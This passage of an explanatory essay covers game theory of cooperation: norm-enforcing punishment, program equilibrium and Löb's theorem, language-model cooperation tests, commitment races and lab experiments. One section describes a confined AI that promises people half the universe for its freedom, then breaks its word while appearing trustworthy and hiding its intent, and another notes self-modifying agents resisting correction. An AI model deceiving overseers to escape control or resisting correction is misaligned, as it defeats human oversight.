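The prisoners can punish only by making everyone suffer, whereas people can single out the person who broke a rule and anyone who failed to punish them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, modelled this in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, individuals interact repeatedly in groups, and strategies that earn more become more common.

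Punishing cheats creates another problem, because the punishers bear the burden while everyone else benefits. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a 1992 result that, even when punishers privately gain more than they lose by punishing, they can become only modestly common, because cooperators who never punish can exploit them.

Boyd and Richerson then considered "moralistic" strategies, which punish cheats and also punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, such a strategy is stable once it is common, but it is just as stable when the behaviour it enforces is useless or harmful. Suppose ten people each lose 5 points a round by performing a pointless ritual. Punishing someone takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the person punished. Someone who skips the ritual saves 5 points but loses 27, because the other nine all punish them. Someone who declines to punish the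 offender saves 1 point and also loses 27. Everyone therefore performs the ritual and nobody has to punish. None of these payoffs depends on whether the ritual benefits the group.

The model in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* assumes that people punish cooperators who don't punish others, which critics call "a questionable assumption about real-world humans". If people rarely do this, the moralistic strategy loses its support, and the ritual may too. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how harmful an outcome punishment can sustain in practice.

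### Do people enforce harmful norms?

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) took a game normally used to study cooperation and removed the benefit of cooperating. They had 232 students in Melbourne play 20 rounds in 58 groups of four. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a group account. In the harmful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 to each of the four members, so the group got back 0.8 for every 1 it put in. Contributing nothing was therefore best for each player and for the group.

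In half the groups, players could also fine one another after seeing the contributions, paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. In the harmful version, players contributed an average of 3.4 units a round with fines and 0.7 without. In a neutral version, where the group got back exactly what it put in, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. Players who gave less than the others in their group received most of the fines, and those who gave more imposed most of them. The software reshuffled the players' labels every round, so it was hard to take revenge on a particular person.

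The extra contributions in the harmful version cost each player only about 11 units over the whole game, or about 2% of the 600 they received. The fines cost more, about 39 units per player, because groups imposed an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds and each point destroyed 4 units. A few groups account for much of this, since the median was only 12 points.

Abbink and colleagues then asked 115 other people how appropriate each contribution was, paying them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Among the 30 raters who had seen records of groups whose members could fine one another, those who had seen more fines condemned zero contributions more strongly. This fits the idea that punishment helps sustain the norm it enforces, though it is only a correlation in a small sample.

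The experiment does not show that punishment can sustain "anything else". A contribution hurts the group as a whole but benefits the other three members, so it looks like generosity, and someone who gives nothing looks like a free rider. The players probably applied a norm that is useful in ordinary life to a game where it did harm. They were also far from full obedience, contributing an average of 3.4 out of a possible 20. Rewards can also raise harmful contributions. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that contributions to an inefficient public good rose when players could reward one another.

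People also punish behaviour that makes their group better off, which the prison's critics thought nobody would have a motive to do. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without fines and ten with them. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put them into a group project, which paid 0.4 to each member for every token contributed. Contributing a token therefore lost the player 0.6 but raised the group's total from 1 to 1.6. Fines again cost the punisher 1 and the target 3.

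In every city, some players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. In some cities, these fines were as harsh as those for free riders. The table gives average contributions out of 20 in the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most.

| City | Antisocial punishment | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines |
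|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Low | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Low | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Low | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | High | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | High | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | High | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Across all 16, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions when fines were possible was −0.90. Where antisocial punishment was common, free riders also responded less to being fined, perhaps because giving more would not have protected them from fines.

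Revenge is a likely motive, since players fined in one round imposed more antisocial fines in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented generous people for making them look bad, or disliked anyone who stood out. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where surveys found greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A single group of students per city is weak evidence about a whole country, and the correlations cannot show that weak institutions cause people to punish cooperators. But the experiment does show that the same power to punish can double cooperation in one group and leave it unchanged in another.

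These findings do not mean that all norms are equally easy to enforce. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* support the view that people mainly object to defection itself, however common it is. Defectors who stand out may receive more punishment partly because punishing a few people takes fewer resources than punishing many. If people do mainly object to defection, punishment supports norms that resemble sharing more readily than arbitrary ones, and the behaviour of Abbink and colleagues' players fits this pattern. Such a bias would favour good outcomes in many ordinary situations, but it comes from human psychology, and the Folk Theorem does not imply it.

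An argument that an outcome is good because it is an equilibrium therefore needs a further reason why good equilibria would prevail. Perhaps the players can talk and change course together, or groups with better customs outlast the rest. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Boyd and Richerson's result prompted theorists to build models of cultural selection to supply such a reason. Making the players more rational cannot supply one, because each prisoner at 99 degrees is already giving the best possible reply to the other 99 prisoners.

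## Do rational agents that can modify themselves reach good outcomes?

A prisoner at 99 degrees cannot do better by choosing another dial setting, but an agent that could change its own decision rule could become the kind of agent others want to cooperate with. Several theorists have worked out how this might happen, even between players who meet only once, and their results are the best argument for the popular claim.

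### Choosing a disposition

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as the basis of a theory of morality. What he calls a straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff, so it bids low in a single round of the bidding game. A constrained maximiser bids high if it expects the other firm to do the same, even when it is certain of the other's high bid and could earn 5 by bidding low. Otherwise it bids low. Gauthier argues that a self-interested agent should choose to become a constrained maximiser, because such agents can cooperate with each other.

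This works only if agents can recognise each other's dispositions fairly well. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser passes for a constrained one and exploits it. In the bidding game, everyone earns 1 by default. Mutual recognition adds 2, exploiting someone adds 4, and being fooled costs 1. The expected payoffs are therefore

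constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq

and constraint pays if p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times larger p must be than q |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

If p is four times q, an agent does better by being constrained only when more than a fifth of the population is constrained. The population is then stable if everyone is constrained or if nobody is. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's calculation and argued that it applies only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. Such a newcomer can take r as given, but rational agents who are all choosing a disposition cannot, because r depends on what the others choose.

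MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, raises a different objection. Suppose A bids first, and bids high because B has a constrained disposition. B can now earn 5 instead of 3 by dropping that disposition. B adopted it to maximise its payoff, and the same reasoning now favours dropping it. So the disposition can win A's cooperation only if B cannot get rid of it.

MacIntosh sees two ways to understand such a disposition. It may be an irrevocable mechanism, in which case B made a rational choice earlier but is no longer choosing rationally when it bids high. Or B may have acquired a new preference for cooperating with like-minded agents, in which case it bids high because it wants to, without being constrained. Either would secure cooperation. But the objection points to a tension in the popular claim, because the more freely agents can modify themselves, the less their present dispositions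 guarantee what they will do later. To be trusted, they must also be able to make a change that they cannot undo.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program can make a disposition both visible and fixed. Suppose each firm submits a program that can read the other firm's program, as in Tennenholtz's theorem. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither firm could gain by submitting a different one.

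The simplest cooperative program compares itself with the other program, bids high if the two are identical, and bids low otherwise. If both firms submit it, each earns 3. A firm that submits anything else against it faces a low bid and earns at most 1. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described this program before Tennenholtz did, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

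Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an extra space in one firm's copy is enough to start a price war. A more flexible program could simulate the other to predict its bid, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. One remedy is for each program to skip the simulation and bid high 1% of the time, and otherwise to copy the simulated bid. The chain of simulations then ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both programs bid high. A program that always bids low earns only 1.04 on average against one that uses this remedy.

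### A proof that makes itself true

FairBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues discuss, bids high if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will bid high against it, and bids low otherwise. No program can exploit it as long as its methods of proof are sound.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other when each can check proofs only up to some long but limited length, although they seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what two such programs would do, about 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both would defect.

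Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement C, if one can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", one can also prove C. This condition does not hold for every C, because a formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. For two FairBots, let C be "both programs bid high". One can prove from their code that if C has a proof, each will find a proof that the other bids high, and so both will bid high. Löb's theorem then implies that C has a proof, which the FairBots find, and they cooperate.

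Critch and colleagues outline how the proof avoids an endless regress:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, both programs bid high."
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable. Combining these two proofs gives a proof that both programs bid high.
3. Because of how the programs work, such a proof makes them both bid high. So if Ψ is provable, both programs bid high. That is exactly Ψ, which means that steps 2 and 3 have proved Ψ.
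4. Ψ is therefore provable, and it follows from Ψ that both programs bid high.

Neither program has to move first or trust the other without proof. FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and defects when it finds none, so the same argument does not show that two FairBots defect. Critch and colleagues also consider the opposite rule, under which a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although the rule sounds more generous, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of mutual defection and both programs find it.

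Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use the same logic. Two institutions could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement would have no legal force, but it would be self-fulfilling if each institution has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. However, greater openness could lead both to defect if they cooperate only because they do not understand each other well enough to expect betrayal.

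The original FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch proves that programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs of up to k characters, provided k is large enough. The programs can differ, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Checking every possible string in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. The programmers would have to anticipate that proof, so the faster programs would be less flexible about whom they can recognise.

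### Language models that can bind themselves

Some AI agents can already negotiate binding arrangements. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each one to maximise its own points. They compared single meetings with four mechanisms that might help the players to cooperate:

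- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, and players see each new partner's record. In a second version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator, whose plan everyone knows, move for them.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay one another depending on how each of them moves.

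In the bidding game, a mediator could bid high if both firms delegate to it, and low for a firm that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than bidding directly, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the other firm delegates too. A contract could require a firm that undercuts the other to pay the other firm 3. Bidding high would then earn 3 whatever the other does, while bidding low would earn 2 if the other bids high and 1 if it bids low. In the experiment, the models proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

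The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which more successful models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average over all combinations of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
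| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, and selection then eliminated it. With a binding arrangement, selfish models mostly cooperated, and their explanations often mentioned their own payoffs. This is good evidence that commitment devices can help self-interested agents, at least in small games where the experimenters enforce the players' agreements.

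It is weaker evidence that such agents will find good outcomes on their own. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But everyone always defecting is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. The gap between 0.23 and 0.80 therefore depended on how these particular models behaved. With reputation, for example, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The simulated selection also began with equal shares of six models, several of which already cooperated, so it does not show what would happen to a population that started out defecting.

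### A Folk Theorem for programs

The same problem arises for programs in general, because Tennenholtz's folk theorem, like the original, allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose both firms submit a program that bids high 1% of the time against an identical program and always bids low against any other. Each earns about 1.03. A firm that submits anything else gets at most 1, so this wasteful arrangement is a program equilibrium.

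Programs can also produce the unequal averages of 1.2 and 4.2 from the repeated game, if the first firm always bids high and the second bids high only 40% of the time. Again, neither can gain by changing its program alone. But if the first firm submits a program that bids low unless the firms get equal shares, and the second submits one that bids low unless it gets 4.2, both programs bid low because the firms have committed to incompatible arrangements.

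Programs can even make bad equilibria harder to escape. In the prison with a hundred dials, doubts about whether anyone would carry out the punishment could let the prisoners escape. Suppose instead that each prisoner submits a program that sets 99 if all the programs are identical and 100 otherwise. A prisoner who submits a different program faces 99 dials at 100 and cannot bring the temperature below 99.3. A single rebel can no longer persuade the others to relent, because their programs set the dials. Two prisoners could still gain by rebelling together.

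Choosing a better program does not solve this either. Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that would be optimal in some general sense and found several obstacles. The best program depends on which others it meets, as the best strategy did in Axelrod's tournaments.

### A race to commit

Self-modification can also make outcomes worse. Suppose two agents have to divide 6 units, and they split them equally if neither makes a commitment. Either can bind itself beforehand to accept no less than 5. If only one does so, the other's best response is to take the remaining 1. If both do, their demands are incompatible and both get nothing.

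| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A commits** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both agents waiting is not an equilibrium, because either could get 5 by committing. There are two equilibria in which one commits and the other gives way, but each agent prefers a different one, and they cannot tell from the game which to expect. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability x. Committing then gives 5(1 − x) on average, and waiting gives 3(1 − x) + x. These are equal when x is 2/3, so both commit at once 4 times in 9, and each gets 5/3 on average. Both agents are rational and know all the payoffs, but each would be better off if neither could commit, since each would then get 3.

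Greedier commitments lower payoffs more. If the only commitment available were to demand at least 4, each agent would make it with probability 1/3, they would clash 1 time in 9, and the average payoff would be 8/3.

If an agent can see that the other has already committed, it does best to give way. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, possibly before it has thought or learned anything about the other. Intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that stops to think may lose to one that doesn't. An agent could bind itself never to give in to commitments, but that is itself a commitment, and two agents that both make it will clash over whose demand should prevail.

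Agents can reach a good outcome if their programs can read each other. Each agent could submit a program that waits if the other program is identical and commits otherwise, which would give them 3 each. But this requires both agents to submit their programs at the same time. If A submits a program that always commits, and B sees it before writing its own, B does best to accept 1.

### Hidden strength and promises that cannot bind

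James Fearon's two explanations of war show how rational parties can fail to reach agreement even without such a race. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. A then expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is private information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B has a secret weapon that raises its own chance of winning to 70%. With the weapon, B would expect 60 from fighting. B would claim to have the weapon whether or not it did, so A learns nothing from the claim. A can offer 60, which B will accept with or without the weapon, and keep 40 for itself. Or it can offer slightly more than 30, which B will accept only if it lacks the weapon. The lower offer gives A an 80% chance of about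 70 and a 20% chance of 20, its expected payoff from war. The average is about 60, so A rationally makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% risk of war.

The other explanation is that the two sides cannot make binding commitments. Now suppose both sides know everything, including that A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. A could then expect 80 from war, so B could not count on keeping more than 20. If this year matters little compared with the years to come, B does better to fight now and expect 30. Both would prefer A to promise never to use its new strength, but nothing would hold A to the promise. Agents that can bind themselves and prove they have done so could avoid this second kind of war, but to avoid the first kind they would also have to be able to prove what they know.

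### Cooperation is not kindness

Results such as FairBot's do not imply that sophisticated agents would be considerate towards much weaker ones. FairBot does bid high against a program that always bids high, because it can prove that this program will cooperate. But Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste of utility and prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would bid low against one that always bids low. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, where cooperating helps to secure the other's cooperation. It exploits the program that always bids high, earning 5 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

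An example common in discussions of AI shows how the same reasoning affects weaker parties. Suppose people have locked up a powerful agent that wants only to make paperclips, and it offers them half of the universe in return for its freedom. They do not understand well how it makes decisions, but they guess there is a 50% chance that it would keep its word. They decide that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough and let it out. They would have done so whether or not the agent was honest, so it gains nothing by being honest, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise.

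The agent would have a reason to keep its word only if the people could tell whether it would. It would then have a reason to make itself easy to understand, but a stronger reason to seem trustworthy while planning to cheat. It might also arrange its code so that a more capable agent could confirm that it intended to cooperate, while people could not detect that it intended to cheat them. In Gauthier's terms, recognition could be reliable among strong agents but poor between strong and weak ones.

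### Distrust between one agent's own selves

An agent that acts over a long period can have similar problems with itself. We can treat each day's decision as the move of a separate player, with every player sharing the same aim. Suppose the agent can take 0, 1 or 2 points each day and its discount factor is 0.9. It always takes 1 because it expects all its later selves to take 0 if it ever takes anything else. Keeping to this pattern is worth 10, while taking 2 today and nothing afterwards is worth 2. No day's self can gain by changing only its own choice, but if they had all taken 2, the result would have been worth 20.

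This pattern is fragile because its threat is empty, since a later self that was supposed to take 0 would rather take 2. But selves that each give extra weight to the present can distrust one another without any empty threats. Suppose that working lowers today's payoff by 2 and raises tomorrow's by 3. Each day's self applies the discount factor of 0.9 and also halves the value of everything after that day. Tomorrow's gain is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35 today, which is less than the 2 lost by working. If the agent expects its later selves to be idle whatever it does, it will be idle today, and its later selves will reason in the same way.

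The same agent could instead expect its later selves to work as long as none of them has skipped a day, and to stop for good once one has. Working today is then worth 2.5 more than being idle, so it works. Both patterns are subgame-perfect equilibria, and every self prefers this one. A modification that forced the agent to work every day would solve the problem, as human devices for self-control sometimes do, but only if tomorrow's self could not reverse it.

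### When an agent can rewrite itself

An agent might also damage itself by changing its own goals or decision rule. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse an agent that can, at every step, choose its next action and replace either its decision rule or its utility function, which scores outcomes. They show that whether this harms the agent depends on how it evaluates the future.

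One example from Everitt and colleagues is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, it can change its utility function so that every outcome gets the highest score. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it makes this change and stops caring about chess. If it judges the future by its present function but fails to foresee that changes will affect its later choices, it is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident. If it uses its present function and foresees these effects, it expects to win fewer games after the change and does not make it. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this last kind makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function.

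The proof gives limited support to the popular claim, for three reasons. The agent's original standard may be bad, and the agent will then resist correction. The agent must also be a perfect optimiser. Finally, the model assumes that the environment does not react to the agent's modifications themselves. Gauthier's argument and program equilibrium depend on the opposite assumption, that an agent benefits from changing its disposition because others see the change and respond to it.

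Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent may choose an option whose discounted value is lower than the best one's by up to a small amount, ε. Because the agent discounts the future, a modification that will do great harm later can seem only slightly bad today. After t steps, the agent may have lost as much as ε/δᵗ⁻¹ of the value still available to it, up to all of that value, where δ is the discount factor.

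If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.9 and the agent can earn at most 1 per step, its future is worth at most 10. The possible loss grows from 0.01 at first to about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67, the agent may have lost everything, even though each of its choices was nearly optimal by its own standards at the time.

Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent optimises perfectly but is slightly wrong about its goals, its environment or the right discount factor, being able to modify itself does not increase its worst possible loss. With the numbers above and an error of 0.01 in the agent's goals, the loss is at most 0.2 however long the agent runs.

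These results describe the worst case, and they assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They show that an almost perfectly rational agent need not have almost the same guarantee as a perfectly rational one, but not that a typical agent would deteriorate.

### Could the agents simply merge?

Optimists can reply that agents this capable would not stay in conflict. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that they could divide the resources without fighting. More ambitiously, they could merge by jointly building a successor that pursues a weighted combination of their aims and giving it all their resources. The successor would have nobody to race against or deceive. Agents that could prove to each other what they know could avoid wars over private information without merging, by each writing a program that reveals its secrets only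 if the other's program does the same.

If agents can do these things, the reply is a good one. In the commitment race, a merged agent would never waste the 6 units. But the reply assumes several abilities that don't follow from being rational:

- Each agent must be able to check that the other has shown its real code, not a fake, and is handing over all its resources. Even real code doesn't reveal a weapon hidden somewhere else.
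- They must transfer control at the same moment, or in steps small enough that neither gains by stopping halfway.
- They must agree to merge before either commits itself to a demand.
- They must agree on how much weight the successor gives to each of their aims.

The last of these is itself a bargaining problem, and reasonable principles can give different answers. Suppose A and B each have an item worth 1 to its owner, which they can keep or give to the other. B's item is worth 3 to A, but A's is worth only 2 to B. Each gets 1 if both keep their items, while A gets 3 and B gets 2 if both give them away.

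John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over having no agreement, which here means that both always give. Gauthier's rule is that each should give up the same proportion of its largest possible gain. That gain is 2.5 for A and 5/3 for B, and under the rule each gets two thirds of its maximum. To achieve this, A always gives and B gives 8 times in 9, so A gets about 2.67 and B about 2.11. A therefore prefers Nash's rule and B prefers Gauthier's. If each agent has modified itself to accept only its preferred rule, they will not merge, and each will get only 1.

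A merger also benefits only those who take part in it. If the two construction firms merged, they would never fight another price war, and the city would pay the high price for every contract.

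## Do people behave as the conditions require?

People forget, misjudge one another and break their resolutions, and they cannot read each other's minds as programs can read each other's code. Still, they often cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Economists and biologists have studied this mostly by paying students to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results show how far people fall short of each condition in the popular claim, and that some of these shortfalls help people cooperate.

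### Patience and the chance of another round

A laboratory cannot run an endless game, so in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced a substitute in which a random draw after each round decides whether the same pair will play another. Both players know the odds. A constant 3/4 chance of another round serves as a δ of 3/4, provided that the players care only about their average earnings.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from 15 papers on experiments of this kind, covering 2,415 subjects. Most subjects seem to understand the odds. When one experimenter asked how long games with a δ of 1/2 and 3/4 would last, the average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

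Roth and Murnighan found only a modest effect. Raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 raised cooperation in the first round from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played only one repeated game under each set of odds. Later experimenters let people play many games, each with a new partner. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often such players would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

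| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly distinguish a game that will probably end at once from one that will last nine or ten rounds. With practice, they learn to defect in the first and cooperate in the second. The figures in the last column are less certain than the rest, because fewer than half of the subjects played fifteen games.

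In the theorem, δ stands for both patience and the chance that the game continues, but the random draw reproduces only the second. Participants have little reason to be impatient in a session of an hour or two, and the one study of personal patience in the survey found no link with cooperation. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, but weak evidence about the effect of patience.

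### Possible but not likely

The Folk Theorem implies that cooperation should disappear when δ is too low for it to be an equilibrium. In such games it nearly does, as the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round fell from 34% in their first game to 14% by their seventh. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, concluded from an earlier experiment that cooperation survives experience only if it can be an equilibrium.

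However, people often don't cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Where δ was high enough to make it one, 51% of subjects cooperated at the start of the first game and 49% at the start of the seventh, but rates varied widely between experiments. In one experiment with a δ of 0.875, 86% of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In another, with a δ of 0.75, hardly anyone did, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

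The two games differed in what a player lost by cooperating alone. This loss was a third of each player's gain from mutual cooperation in the first game and eight times that gain in the second. The equilibrium condition does not include this loss, because it assumes that each player knows the other is following grim trigger. Real players do not know this, and economists call their doubt strategic uncertainty.

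One way to measure its effect is to ask how confident a player must be that the other is following grim trigger, rather than defecting in every round, before grim trigger becomes the better choice. For the two construction firms at a δ of 0.9, the answer was 1/17. At lower values of δ, a firm needs more confidence:

| δ in the bidding game | Confidence needed to prefer grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
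| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

High bids are an equilibrium in every row, but at a δ of 0.5 the slightest doubt makes bidding low the better choice. In the two experiments just described, the same calculation puts the confidence a player needs in the other's cooperation at about 5% for the game in which most people cooperated and 80% for the game in which hardly anyone did.

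Theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the required confidence is 50% or less. In the pooled data, 56% of subjects started their seventh game by cooperating when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16% when it was not. Cooperation became very common only when the required confidence was far below 50%. People do not reliably choose the best equilibrium, even when it is better for everyone and fairly safe. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) have extended the measure to games with more than two players.

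This partly solves the problem of equilibrium selection, which the Folk Theorem leaves open. But chance also affects whether people cooperate. People whose last partner began by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner, usually a different person. Those whose last game had lasted fifteen rounds were 6 points more likely to cooperate than those whose game had lasted five, although the length was random. Two groups with the same payoffs and δ might therefore settle into different habits if their initial confidence was close to the threshold.

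Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, found that people who could communicate were more optimistic that their partner would cooperate and more certain of their estimates.

### The strategies people use

A strategy in a repeated game can be arbitrarily complex, but people mostly use a few simple ones. Researchers infer these by finding the mixture of strategies that best fits subjects' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. Some instead ask subjects to write down a complete plan, and the two methods give broadly similar results.

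Constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the behaviour in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette tabulate. The mixture shifts with the incentives. In one pair of experiments with a δ of 0.75, an estimated 66% of subjects used constant defection when the gain from cheating was large. When the gain was small, an estimated 55% used tit-for-tat and none used constant defection.

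People therefore support cooperation by threatening to punish, as the theory supposes. But tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect, as the bidding game showed, because a patient player would rather forgive than retaliate. Its popularity means many people either do not notice that carrying out the threat is against their own interest or do not care. If others expect them to carry it out anyway, this departure from ideal rationality makes cooperation easier.

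### When everyone knows the last round

People cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known end, although they never would if they reasoned as backward induction requires. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people stop cooperating as they gain experience. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed older data and ran a new experiment to find out.

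The older data came from 340 subjects in five experiments. Average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. In the new experiment, subjects played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult.

In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in the first round rose to almost 90%, while cooperation near the end declined. Embrey and colleagues explain both trends by what they call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the other does too, and defects from then on. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so learning a threshold strategy makes them cooperate more in the early rounds. But the best reply to someone who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so experienced players gradually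 start defecting earlier.

This is backward induction, but it happens slowly, through trial and error instead of reasoning. After 30 games it had not reached the first round of the easy eight-round game. Computer simulations based on the subjects' learning suggest that some cooperation could persist for much longer.

People cooperate more in longer games, and a common explanation is that they cannot reason back through many rounds. One experiment tested this by comparing an eight-round game whose payoffs made cooperation difficult with a four-round game whose payoffs made it easier. In both, a player needed to be roughly 40% confident of meeting a grim-trigger player for cooperating to be worthwhile. If the number of steps were the obstacle, people should have cooperated more in the longer game, but between about 40% and 60% began by cooperating in both. Length seems to matter mainly because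 it leaves more rounds in which players can benefit from cooperating, while the loss from trusting a defector once stays the same.

The failure to carry backward induction through therefore increases cooperation. Perfectly rational players with common knowledge of their rationality would earn less.

### What people expect of one another

A Nash equilibrium requires players to be right about each other's strategies. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, tested whether people are by paying subjects for accurate predictions. Some of the 302 subjects played games of exactly eight rounds, and the rest played games with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one, which also last eight rounds on average. From the fifth game on, each subject stated in every round the probability that the partner would cooperate.

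Subjects predicted their partners' choices well on average, and their predictions depended sensibly on the kind of game. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, subjects who knew which round was the last put the chance of cooperation in round eight below 60%, while those whose game might continue put it above 95%. Subjects cannot have based these beliefs only on their partners' past play, because the partners had behaved identically.

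Subjects made small errors in predicting cooperation, and these affected how they played. In round seven of the eight-round game, they overestimated cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 80% of subjects cooperated more than was best against the people they actually met, which helps explain why cooperation unravels so slowly. In games with no known end, subjects underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points and missed some profitable partnerships as a result.

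Beliefs also differed widely between people and did not converge. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same as long as nobody defects, so a player who never sees a defection cannot learn how the partner would have responded to one. Kalai and Lehrer's rational learners face the same limit. Even so, people's strategies were mostly close to the best replies to their own beliefs.

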